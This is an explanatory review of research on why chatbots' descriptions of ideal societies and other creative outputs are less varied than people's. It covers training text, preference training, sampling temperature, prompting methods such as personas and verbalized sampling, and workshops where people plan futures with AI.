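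A model's utopias could nearly all be different and still be much more alike than people's, because a long text contains many choices. Suppose a utopia involves ten independent choices, such as its energy source and its form of government, and a model makes the most common choice 80% of the time. Two of its utopias will agree on at least six of the ten choices on average, but only about one pair in a hundred will agree on all ten. If people instead divide equally among five options for each choice, two of their utopias will agree on about two of the ten on average. Some themes tended to appear together in Lantta's texts, which suggests that the choices are not independent in practice. This would further reduce the number of different combinations.

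A better reason for doubt is that people describing a good society are usually trying to say what they want, and many want the same things. People taking the Divergent Association Task are instead trying to name ten unrelated words, which they can do in countless ways. People's utopias may therefore vary much less than their ideas for using a fork, as the four-country research and the survey of American students suggest. If so, models' utopias could be just as repetitive as their answers in the experiments above and still be only slightly less varied than people's.

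The drone survey weakens this objection, because people's answers were still more varied than the models' on a question about preferences. But that result comes from a single narrow question with short answers. It is therefore reasonable to expect chatbots' utopias to vary less than people's, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate of how much less. Lantta's observation that identical requests produced very similar futures fits this expectation, but it also lacks a human baseline.

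A direct test could overturn the inference. Suppose a hundred people each write 300 words about an ideal society, a chatbot does the same a hundred times, and coders record who owns things, who works and who decides in each text. If the effective number of combinations of institutions were 12 for the people's texts and 11 for the chatbot's, with uncertainty larger than the difference, the analogy would fail for that chatbot. It would also fail if the gap appeared only in style, as in the comparison of essays in *emb-diversity*, or disappeared once the human and model texts were equally long.

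An easier test would ask several questions that range from pure invention to shared values, such as how else to use a brick, what new public holiday to create and how to divide an inheritance fairly. If the gap between people and models shrank steadily as the questions depended more on values, it would be a mistake to extend the creativity results to utopias. If the gap stayed about the same, the analogy between creativity tasks and utopias would be much stronger.

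## How training narrows the answers

If chatbots' utopias do vary less than people's, the cause is probably how companies train the models. The text a base model learns from could be narrow to begin with, or post-training could remove much of the model's variety. Researchers have tested these possibilities on metaphors, colours and policy advice, so applying the results to utopias again requires some inference.

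### The training text

While a base model learns to continue text, the software keeps adjusting it to make the token that really came next more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If continuation i follows a passage in a share qᵢ of the training text, and the model gives it a probability of pᵢ, the average penalty is

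average penalty = −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ

The average penalty is lowest when every pᵢ equals qᵢ, so a common way of describing the future becomes a probable continuation. Suppose electricity comes from sunlight in 60% of descriptions of 2050, from wind in 20%, from fusion in 15% and from rivers in 5%. A model that reproduces these shares has an average penalty of about 1.06, compared with about 1.26 for a model that assigns 85% to sunlight, 9% to wind, 5% to fusion and 1% to rivers.

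An ideal base model would therefore be as varied as its training text. In their review, however, Sourati and colleagues describe next-token prediction as inherently smoothing over outliers and reinforcing dominant patterns. That may well happen in practice, since the training text contains few examples of a rare idea and the model may learn it badly, but the penalty itself doesn't favour smoothing.

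Even a model that perfectly matched its training text could produce monotonous utopias, because how often each idea appears depends on the context. The training text of a large model probably includes More, Fourier and Morris, as well as sermons about the kingdom of God. But few sermons follow a phrase like "a preferable future in 2050", which sounds more like a strategy report or a magazine feature. Lantta notes that professional futurists often ignore religion. Chatbots could therefore leave religion out because the request resembles writing that rarely mentions it, even if the rest of the training text is full of it.

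Lantta offers a broader explanation, that the "most likely" cause of the bias in the chatbots' futures is secular, Western and mostly English-language training text. Lantta supports this with studies in which models' answers matched the values of Western, English-speaking countries, and points out that much of the text comes from internet forums such as Reddit. The explanation is plausible, but Lantta infers it from other people's research and did not test it. A test would have required access to the three companies' training text, or at least requests in other languages. Lantta made all the requests in English and accepts that requests in Chinese might have led to different conclusions.

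Some of the thesis's findings also fit this explanation poorly. Lantta observes that the chatbots take themes from present-day discussion of the future and amplify them "to a degree that seems unnatural". The training text can explain why mindfulness appears in the futures, but if mindfulness appears far more often there than in human writing about the future, something else must have increased it. Lantta found no explanation in earlier research for why the preferable futures were more spiritual than the probable ones.

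Researchers could test the training-text explanation on OLMo 3, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training text. They could count how often descriptions of the future in that text mention religion or a guaranteed income, then compare the counts with the models' own utopias. However, in a preliminary analysis for *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), Fortier, Chen and West found that an idea's frequency in the training text could not by itself predict which answers models would converge on.

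### Why models from different companies agree

Companies collect much of their training text from the same public web pages, so their models could easily learn the same clichés. Lantta considers this the most likely reason the Chinese chatbot Deepseek did not stand out from the two American ones, but grants that the companies may have made similar design choices.

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divided up social budgets for Spain and Germany and showed much the same bias for both countries. The paper attributes this to the training text, in which housing and youth unemployment get far more attention than pensions and healthcare. However, agreement between the models is weak evidence for this explanation, because the companies also use similar post-training methods. The paper links one difference between the models, whether they concentrated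 the money or spread it out, partly to post-training.

Models can also become alike by learning from one another. As Fortier and colleagues explain, good data is scarce and human annotation is expensive, so organisations use existing models to write training text for new ones. The new models can inherit and amplify the old ones' lack of variety. If developers repeat this over several generations, the rarest kinds of text tend to disappear. For example, a vision that makes up 1% of a model's utopias has about a 13% chance of being absent from a sample of 200. If it is absent, a new model that learned about utopias only from that sample would have no example of it to imitate.

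Developers may also collect model-written text by accident, because people post it online. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found that Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts each varied less in writing complexity after the release of ChatGPT. When three models polished texts that people had written earlier, the variation in complexity also fell, but the meaning stayed almost the same. The research therefore documents a more uniform style but provides little evidence about whether the ideas on the web are narrowing.

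Models still differ from one another. Lantta speculates that Gemini's relative emphasis on transhumanism may be related to the transhumanist Ray Kurzweil's prominent role at Google, and cites research showing that models tend to reflect their developers' views.

### How ratings concentrate the answers

Developers usually start post-training with the examples of good answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. In the preference training that often follows, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and the software turns many such choices into a score for each answer. In the usual method, the scores r are chosen to fit the formula

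chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The software then makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier probabilities. In theory, the best compromise between the two is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With a small β, the scores matter more and the old probabilities matter less. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular variant, aims for the same result without calculating separate scores.

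Suppose a model describes garden cities half the time and orbital colonies the other half, and raters prefer the garden city in 60% of comparisons. The difference in scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 1, the trained model describes garden cities 60% of the time, matching the raters' choices. If β is 0.1, the ratio of garden cities to colonies becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the colonies almost disappear even though raters preferred them in 40% of comparisons. Real training rarely reaches this theoretical result, but the example shows how a mild majority preference can lead to nearly uniform answers.

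Ratings could affect the content of utopias in a similar way. Raters would presumably choose a society that honours every tradition more often than one that bans religion or one that makes everybody go to church. Raters who disagree strongly about what makes a good society might still agree on the vaguest answer as their second choice.

Another proposal is that raters favour text that feels familiar, whatever it is about. If familiarity adds α × ln(old probability) to an answer's score, the formula becomes

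new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

when the answers are otherwise equally good. This has the same form as lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers and becomes a permanent part of the model. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, as at a temperature of 0.5, and sunlight would gain on the other energy sources even if no rater cared where electricity comes from. The algebra shows only what would follow if raters had this habit. To find out whether they do, researchers could ask them to choose between answers of equal quality that a base model considers more and less probable.

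### How much sameness comes before post-training

Fortier and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find which stage of training is responsible for the sameness. They conclude that it probably originates in base models and that post-training reveals and magnifies it. They began with two OLMo 3 models and two Tülu 3 models (built on Meta's Llama 3.1), whose developers had released versions from several points in post-training. Each version answered each of the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* 50 times. The final step in the table below rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

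| Model | Average similarity after supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After training on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3, 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The answers were already similar after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Largely the same requests drew the most uniform answers at each stage. Fortier and colleagues describe the later increases as modest, which fits OLMo better than Tülu. By the standard of the *Artificial Hivemind* reanalysis, answers with an average similarity near 0.7 can still give different ideas, so the smaller Tülu model's answers may have been fairly varied until DPO.

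The comparison also cannot show what fine-tuning changed, because it excludes the base models. These models do not reliably answer requests, so Fortier and colleagues studied them separately, using metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope.

The researchers first fine-tuned the 8B base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 ordinary examples of requests and answers, plus 30 metaphors about other topics. None of the 30 used the comparisons they were watching for. The resulting model still repeated certain comparisons, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. On average, the most common comparison made up 39% of the 100 metaphors for each topic. It still made up 30% when the researchers turned off a sampling setting that discarded the least likely tokens.

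Then they added one metaphor for each of the five topics to the training examples. When the added metaphors used the existing favourite comparisons, the average share of those comparisons rose from 39% to 69%. When they used the sixth most common comparisons, those comparisons reached only 1% to 12%. The researchers also tried food comparisons, such as "Time is a sandwich", but the model never adopted them.

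Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify sameness but cannot introduce it is too strong as a general rule. The model learned to call time a sandwich once the training set contained five to seven copies of the example. Commercial post-training uses far more examples than this experiment did, and the researchers acknowledge that a broad change in the examples might have different effects.

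Their last experiment used three base models with no post-training. Each completed a sentence such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The answers varied, comparing time to things such as a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence to imitate a chatbot, the answers converged.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
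| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

Each percentage is the share of answers that used the most common comparison. Base models from three developers agreed on doubt and language, so some of the similarity between companies' models seems to exist before post-training. Time is an extreme case, as it was in the reanalysis of *Artificial Hivemind*. For nostalgia and hope, about two-thirds or more of the answers did not use the most common comparison.

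How similar a base model's answers are also depends on the text before the request. When the researchers first showed Llama three well-known metaphors, 99% of its metaphors for time used a river or a thief. After three less conventional metaphors, only 29% did, and the rest used 26 other comparisons. No single figure can therefore describe how much of the sameness exists before post-training.

Post-training can also change which answer is most common. Llama's base model most often compared language to a bridge and hope to a light, but after the first fine-tuning experiment the most common comparisons were a map and a compass. By analogy, a base model might already lean towards a few kinds of utopia, and post-training could still determine which of them users see.

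These results suggest that post-training could also narrow utopias by fixing who is speaking, even if the model can still imitate all the other speakers. A base model that continues "In a good society" could be continuing a sermon, a party manifesto or a child's homework, whereas an assistant always answers as the same helpful speaker.

The three base models, however, are recent enough to have learned from web pages that contain chatbots' answers. Fortier and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge. A phrase like "Sure! Happy to help" might lead any of these models to imitate earlier chatbots, in which case some of the sameness in base models would come from other models' post-training. Repeating the experiment on a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would help settle this.

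Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, put more emphasis on post-training. They compared five pairs of small open models, with one model in each pair trained on preferences and the other not. In one task, models named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk". The researchers simulated 150 people per model, by either raising the temperature or describing a different person in each prompt, and asked each simulated person twice.

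Asking each person twice matters because answers can vary even when people share the same associations. If everyone is equally unsure whether chalk is white or grey, the answers will be mixed, but each person's second answer will differ from their first about as much as two people's answers differ. The colours real people chose varied more between people than within one person, which indicates that they have different associations. In the other task, participants judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third, and the researchers estimated whether the group held more than one concept of each.

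No model was as diverse as people on these measures, and the models trained on preferences were generally less diverse than their counterparts. In four of the five pairs, the counterpart had already been fine-tuned on instructions, so the difference mostly reflects preference training. The preferences in those four pairs came from AI systems. Only Llama-Chat was trained on human ratings, and Murthy and colleagues compared it with its base model, so that comparison mixes the effects of instruction fine-tuning and preference training.

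The two sets of experiments are compatible. Fortier and colleagues found that preference training increased similarity in all four models they followed, and Murthy and colleagues found a lack of diversity even in models without preference training, which suggests that the narrowing starts earlier. Fortier and colleagues also cite research by Shypula and colleagues in which models trained on preferences sometimes scored higher than base models on diversity when the measure took quality into account. This matters for utopias, since a base model could look inventive partly because some of its texts make no sense.

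### Existing policies and new ones

Some of the chatbots' futures combine new technology with much the same institutions as today. An experiment published in 2026 might seem to explain why. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested whether chatbots favour existing arrangements (*Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, *Environmental Research Communications*).

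Each policy question sets lower emissions against animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an example in which a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot recommends keeping it.

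The researchers used 24 basic scenarios, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. This came to 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots, or 28,800 answers. The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time for existing plans and about 34% for new ones. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models showed the same pattern. A separate AI model sorted the answers, and one researcher checked a sample by hand.

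Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports that the chatbots were 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course. That figure is an odds ratio, and the rate only about doubled, from 34% to 70%. Those two rates give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the published 7.5 presumably comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios.

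The experiment doesn't establish which stage of training is responsible. People show the same tendency, so the chatbots could have learned it from human writing. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), people read about a town layout that favoured walking and cycling. They rated it lower if told it was planned than if told it already existed.

The experiment has limited bearing on utopias. Its chatbots had to decide whether to keep or change a policy, whereas someone who asks for an ideal society has already asked for change. They were also biased towards whatever policy the prompt described as existing, whether or not it helped the climate. A chatbot told that a town already chooses its government by lottery might defend the lottery as readily as it would defend a parliament elsewhere.

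Researchers at the University of British Columbia, whose article allAfrica published as *AI Is Bad for the Environment*, asked four chatbots about the causes, consequences and solutions of nine environmental problems. The chatbots rarely mentioned radical solutions and avoided ideas such as rethinking endless economic growth. They more often suggested greener technology and public education, which resembles a utopia that keeps the present economy and runs it on cleaner energy. But questions about solving today's problems invite more cautious answers than a request for a utopia does.

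A direct test would be to ask a model for a utopia after telling it who owns the land in the present society, with companies as the owners in half the prompts and the public in the other half. If the utopias usually kept the system in the prompt, the bias towards existing arrangements would extend to visions of the future. If the same system appeared regardless of the prompt, the cause would have to be something else.

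### Shared values as an explanation

Models may also describe similar utopias because the people they learned from want similar things. Most people want health, safety and a clean environment, so models can be expected to include these in a good society. On this view, uniform utopias reflect common human values fairly accurately, without distortion from training.

Models reproduce some human tendencies closely enough to make this plausible. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeated a classic experiment in which people divide a budget between highways and car safety, and found that models, like people, tend to stay near the existing split. In the Waterloo experiment, chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in regions where more people buy them, although the rate was below actual adoption in almost every region. Anthropocene Magazine suggests outdated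 training text as one possible reason, which would mean the models reflect what people used to do.

Other findings are harder to explain by shared values. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes moral dilemmas in which models favoured inaction more strongly than people do. Unlike people's advice, the models' advice also depended on whether a question was worded for a yes or a no. A model can't have learned a bias from human values if people don't have it, so at least some regularities in models' advice must come from how they work or how developers train them.

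*Greener Than Humans?* (2026) reports that the 31 models it tested often expressed greener attitudes than people in German surveys, with no systematic link to a model's size or origin. Green utopias from so many models may therefore overstate how much people agree about the environment. But Germans are only one possible comparison group. A model could also match the average person's attitude while leaving out everyone who disagrees. In *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that when six models simulated the views of 978 Americans, the simulated opinions were less diverse than the real ones.

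The best way to separate shared values from an effect of training is to ask about things on which people disagree. If 95% of people want clean rivers and 95% of a model's utopias have them, either shared values or training could explain the result. But suppose 60% of people want the public to own the land and 40% want households to own it. A model that reproduced human values would choose public ownership in roughly 60% of its utopias. If it did so in 95%, training would have made a modest majority's view look nearly unanimous.

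Researchers would need to ask many such questions and see whether models agree more on the questions where people agree more. They should also compare the models' answers with utopias from the training text, because people who write online may want different things from people who answer surveys. If a model's utopias matched those in the training text in both content and variety, any difference from the survey answers would come from who writes online. If the base model's utopias matched the training text but the finished assistant's were much more uniform, post-training would be the likely cause.

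## How prompts, sampling and human partners change the range

Chatbot users can change their prompts, and some can change how the model samples its answers, even though they can't retrain it. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 tested such changes on stories, jokes, product ideas and news articles. None recorded who owns things or who makes decisions in a utopia, so any effect on institutions has to be inferred from changes in content.

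### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely, including ones that make no sense. Suppose a model has written "The rule-makers take office by" and gives 98.9% to "election" and 1% to "lottery", with the last 0.1% spread evenly over 10,000 unsuitable words. At a temperature of 1.2, "lottery" rises to 2.1% and the unsuitable words together rise to 1.4%. At 2, "lottery" reaches only 2.3%, while the unsuitable words take 74%. Software can discard the least likely words before one is chosen, but a strict cut-off would discard "lottery" too.

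Thennal and Hatzel tried temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 on three versions of a small OLMo 3 model from successive points in post-training. An automatic judge read a story by one version and chose which of two others was more like it, one by the same version or one from elsewhere. For the version with only supervised fine-tuning, the judge chose the same version's story 99.2% of the time at temperature 0.2 and 76.9% at 1.0. Temperature made little difference for the two versions that had also gone through preference training, as commercial chatbots usually have.

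Results at temperatures above 1.0 are mixed. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), answers kept getting more varied up to a temperature of 2.0. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), which examines conversations between several models, found the most variety within a conversation at intermediate temperatures. At 2.0, some model families produced surprisingly similar conversations. The paper suggests that once a text loses coherence, later replies can't develop it in a distinct direction.

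Quality can drop well before that. When GPT-4o rewrote news articles at a temperature of 1.2 for *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), the new versions tended to contain fewer numbers and names. A utopia with the same problem would be vaguer about how long people work or which body makes the laws. Temperature doesn't seem to change style much either, since *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic effect. For a finished chatbot, a higher temperature will probably change individual words more than the institutions in its utopias.

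### Asking for another one

In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) describe an experiment that closely resembles Lantta's follow-up requests. They had 99 people and 99 separate sessions with GPT-4o each produce ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time, with the earlier ideas still available. To keep chatbots out of the human sample, they had excluded anyone who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens.

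The researchers used language models to classify each idea by area of fitness, psychological need and type of product, which gave 28 categories and 810 possible combinations. This method is closer to comparing institutions than comparing embeddings is. In their data, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a cosine similarity of 0.71, while two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37.

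| Source of ideas | Different combinations in all 990 ideas | Categories covered by ten first ideas | New categories per further idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 14.29 | 1.020 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 8.71 | 1.023 |
| GPT-4o as famous fitness innovators | 164 | 12.32 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4o as ordinary people | 208 | 14.05 | 0.875 |

Each new idea could add up to three categories, and people and plain GPT-4o both added about one. But the model's sessions all covered similar categories. Overall, they produced fewer than half as many combinations as people's did, and raising the temperature didn't bring the number up to the human level. Someone who keeps asking a chatbot for another utopia may therefore get as much variety as they would from a person, but other users may get largely the same series.

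A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did worse on first answers, which matter most for people who ask only once. Its first ideas from ten sessions covered only 4.22 categories on average, where 3 would mean that all ten sessions had started with the same kind of product.

In a more elaborate follow-up, Deng and colleagues told GPT-4o to write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then expand them into full ideas. Across 83 sessions, this raised the number of combinations from 85 to 152. By comparison, 83 people working normally reached 196, and a separate group of 83 people who followed a similar procedure reached only 184. For utopias, the equivalent would be to ask for ten one-line constitutions and make them differ before asking for any description of daily life.

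Thennal and Hatzel tested a stricter version on stories. They showed each model every earlier story by all the models in its group and asked it to write one as different from them as possible. The models repeated themselves less, but their stories still resembled one another far more than they resembled human ones. Neither experiment establishes how the extra variety affected quality.

### Several answers with their probabilities

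Verbalized sampling means asking a model for several responses, say five, instead of one, and having it state a probability for each (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Verbalized Sampling*). The prompt can also ask only for unusual responses, such as those with a stated probability below 10%.

The method came from the idea that raters favour familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers scored as equally correct, Zhang and colleagues found that raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the answer that was more probable under a base model. They argue that a trained model returns the most typical joke when asked for one, but something closer to the spread it learned as a base model when asked for jokes with probabilities. For example, models asked directly to name a US state kept naming California and Texas, among a few others. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, the average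 of ten lists closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

Verbalized sampling produced poems, stories and jokes that were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking directly, and more diverse than those from repeatedly asking for another one. It recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Human ratings rose by 25.7%, although the researchers noticed that quality declines when they ask for too many answers in one prompt.

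Later tests were less favourable. *Creative Priming* (2026) compared direct requests with a version of the method that asked for unlikely answers, using four models. Judged quality fell on two of them, from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. Part of the loss may come from asking for unlikely answers, since some are unlikely because they are bad.

Asking the model for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as or worse than asking for all the answers in one list. On a set of simple questions, lists of up to 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

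A user who gets five utopias at once can at least compare them. The gains in stories and jokes suggest that the method changes content as well as wording. But five short sketches leave less room to describe institutions than one long description does, and the list could easily include an island, a desert and a space station that are all governed by the same kind of elected council.

### Personas, traditions and languages

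Assigning a persona, which means telling the model to answer as a particular person, had a large effect on the fitness products, as the table above shows. Personas chosen for their creativity were not the best ones. Deng and colleagues drew their ordinary personas at random from a public collection of over 200,000 invented people, including a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. GPT-4o matched people's total of 208 combinations with these personas, but produced only 164 with personas of famous innovators, such as the founder of Lululemon. Deng and colleagues think the innovators are too closely associated with one another in the training text.

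The ordinary personas made each session more repetitive because the model kept returning to the persona's concerns. Revising short titles first largely removed this problem. Together, the two methods produced 240 combinations in 83 sessions, more than the 196 from people. This is the clearest case of a prompt change removing the diversity gap, though a diverse set of product ideas may still contain few that anyone would buy. Deng and colleagues leave the relation between diversity and usefulness for later research.

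Personas may not work as well on utopias. A model asked to write as a beekeeper might add more bees to its ideal society but keep the same elected council. In experiments on colours and concepts by Murthy and colleagues, models given different personas were still less diverse than people, so the success with fitness products may not extend to what people believe or want.

Naming a tradition or a period may not widen the range much either. Cooney's chatbot left out religion even though the prompt included a pope's name. Chambers's *AI images for dreaming or ghosting?* describes a similar result from the artist Eryk Salvaggio, who asked an image generator for the future as imagined in four historical eras. The pictures were very similar, and all had hovering cylindrical objects.

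Language is another way to vary the starting point. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* had models do their intermediate reasoning in various languages. Mixing languages at a temperature of 1.0 gave about as much diversity as English at 2.0, which should avoid some of the incoherence of the higher temperature. A model reasoning in Swahili won't necessarily describe East African institutions, so researchers would have to check the institutions in its answers, ideally with readers who know the region.

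### Pooling several models

Asking several chatbots instead of one widens the range of ideas only if their most common answers differ. Lantta's three chatbots differed on traditional culture, which Gemini hardly ever mentioned, so someone who had used only Gemini would have seen more of it by switching.

Using a different model adds little variety to stories. Thennal and Hatzel showed human readers a story by one model and asked whether a story by another model or one by a person was more similar to it. The readers chose the other model's story 91.1% of the time. There were only 28 comparisons, but automatic methods gave similar results on a much larger set.

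Letting the models talk to each other does not fix the sameness of their output, according to *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, in which the models' conversations converged in meaning. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* proposes a router, a program that picks a suitable model for each request. Pooling equally good models does not lower quality, but adding a weak model for variety means that some users get its answers.

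### One request with limits and one without

A bare request might be "Describe an ideal society in 300 words." A second might add "in the tradition of Benedictine monasteries, with no economic growth and no central administration". Benedictine monks own nothing individually, divide the day between prayer and work, and obey an abbot they elect.

The second request should produce something most chatbot utopias lack, and it challenges an assumption that may be part of the word "utopia". In *When happy accidents spark creativity*, Epstein, Schroeder and Newman (2022) argue that the idea of a more evolved future society is rooted in endless growth, and contrast it with Indigenous worldviews in which people live in lasting balance with nature.

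A researcher can't tell which prompt produces more diverse answers from one answer to each. The comparison would need perhaps a hundred answers per prompt, each from a fresh conversation, and would have to exclude any details the prompt specified.

| | Bare request | Request with a tradition and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Settled by the prompt | The society is ideal | It is monastic and has no growth or central administration |
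| Differences that shouldn't count | New place names or machines around the same institutions | Bells, robes and herb gardens around the same institutions |
| Differences that should count | Who owns the land, who must work, who makes the rules | How houses settle disputes, what happens to unbelievers, whether members can leave |

Researchers would first have to check that the second set followed the instructions. A "Coordinating Council" that allocates grain to every valley is a central administration whatever its name, and so is an AI system that does the same job. A chatbot's answer could easily slip back towards the usual utopia by including such a system.

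Suppose the bare request gives an effective number of 3 combinations of institutions and the monastic one gives 2. The monastic answers are unlike the others but less varied. If half the users made each request and the two sets of answers shared no combinations, the effective number for the whole group would be about 4.9. If everybody switched to the monastic request, it would fall to 2. A detailed prompt can give one user an unusual utopia, but a group gains variety only if its members write different prompts.

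### Planning the future with a model

People often use a model's text as material for their own thinking. In *The Time Machine*, Ferrer i Picó, Catta-Preta and colleagues (2025) designed a system that uses GPT-4 to write scenarios of the future from information users enter. They wrote three versions of the prompt and ran six trials with 222 participants in total. With suitable prompts, over 70% of the scenarios led to discussion, and more than half contained new ideas.

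These figures measure whether scenarios are useful to a team, not whether different teams received different scenarios. Six teams could each be given the same idea and all find it new. A scenario can also be useful because its mistakes start a good discussion.

*Co-Creating the Future with AI* (Persson, Amann and colleagues) describes a workshop in which people made more of the choices. Ten managers from a municipal energy and environmental company were planning the future of recycling in Borås, Sweden. They worked from a table of seven themes with two or three possible directions each, which allowed 288 combinations. One theme was whether households, companies or the public sector would manage most waste. Two groups each picked a combination, and a facilitator had ChatGPT turn it into a scenario for 2045 while the managers listened to a presentation.

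ChatGPT wrote the two scenarios in a somewhat similar style. Their content differed where the groups of managers had chosen different directions, which happened on three of the seven themes, including who manages the waste. The institutional difference therefore came from the managers. ChatGPT also treated at least one trend as good that some managers had considered bad, which started a discussion.

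Six of the ten managers answered a survey afterwards, and they tended to agree that they felt ownership of the scenarios and that ChatGPT had added value. The study had no comparison group working without AI, and Persson and colleagues say it could be considered a pilot test. Still, the procedure would be easy to adapt for utopias. If people first chose who owns the land and who makes the rules, the model would have less room to give its usual answers.

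The least encouraging case comes from Utrecht University, where Josie Chambers had students use an image generator to picture a utopian and a dystopian 2060 built around an emerging technology. She wanted to expose the students' assumptions so they could question them. One group presented a utopia in which maize grew in water for biofuel, and acknowledged that some of the aquatic life would die out.

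According to Chambers, the exercise mostly reinforced the assumptions. The students became attached to their early images and adjusted details, then invented stories to explain what the pictures already showed. Nearly a quarter of the images contained no recognisable people, and 85% of those with people showed only white people, although the class had discussed this bias. Many of the dystopias were nearly the same as the utopias, but with bad weather and broken machines.

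Chambers repeated the exercise with another year's students, who first read most of the essay about the first attempt. They also discarded their first images and worked out the wider consequences of their technology. Some of the results were more nuanced, but the students' ideas became flatter again when they moved from stories back to images. This is one teacher's judgement. No class did the exercise without AI, so some of the clichés may have been the students' own.

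The exercise by Epstein and colleagues went better, perhaps because people wrote before they saw any images. In 2021, visitors to an event at the MIT Media Lab worked in pairs to write 32 short utopias. Although the event had an ecological theme, the visions ranged from wind turbines and futuristic space suits to local economies and traditional medicine. The researchers then turned each text into an image and interviewed ten participants. Most had new ideas after seeing the image, often because it differed from what they had imagined. One participant who had asked for views of the ocean got a beach with people but no sea, and began to think about the role of relationships in public spaces.

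The image generator of 2021 followed instructions poorly, and some of its value came from its mistakes. Epstein and colleagues worried that more realistic systems would produce fewer useful surprises. Participants also kept their original texts, so the images could add to their visions without replacing them.

### Better for each writer, narrower for the group

Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave an early warning that AI help can narrow the range of stories a group writes. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, they found that AI help made individual writers' stories more creative but also more alike.

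Later work found a similar pattern outside fiction. Deng and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues' (2026) analysis of over 41 million research papers, in which AI tools increased individual scientists' productivity while science as a whole covered a smaller range of topics. The size of the effect on stories is less certain. Deng and colleagues tested their own product ideas with the type of similarity measure that Doshi and Hauser had used. It ranked people and models in the same order as their categories did, but made the gap between people and plain GPT-4o look two to three times as large. Some of the similarity between AI-assisted stories could also come from similar wording.

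AI help doesn't always make a collection of texts less varied. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* found that articles rewritten by a model can make news more varied. The effect depends on what people would have written without AI. A newsroom that would have copied a report almost word for word has little variety to lose, while a hundred people with different ideas about the good society have much more.

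Suppose a hundred people each have their own idea for how to govern a utopia, and many of them are rather weak. A chatbot offers everyone the same five well-developed systems. Eighty people prefer one of these to their own idea and switch, 16 to each system, and the other 20 keep what they had. Eighty utopias have improved by their writers' own standards and none has become worse, but the effective number of systems of government has fallen from 100 to about 11.

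The group lost variety because the chatbot gave everyone the same suggestions, though each writer acted reasonably. If it had offered each person a different set of five systems, as it might with a different persona for each conversation, all eighty could have improved their utopias without making them more alike.

The writers would have trouble noticing the problem on their own. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* points out that people can discuss an ideal they have all seen in a book or advertisement, but conversations with chatbots are mostly private. The eighty writers would have to read one another's utopias to find out how many had chosen the same government.
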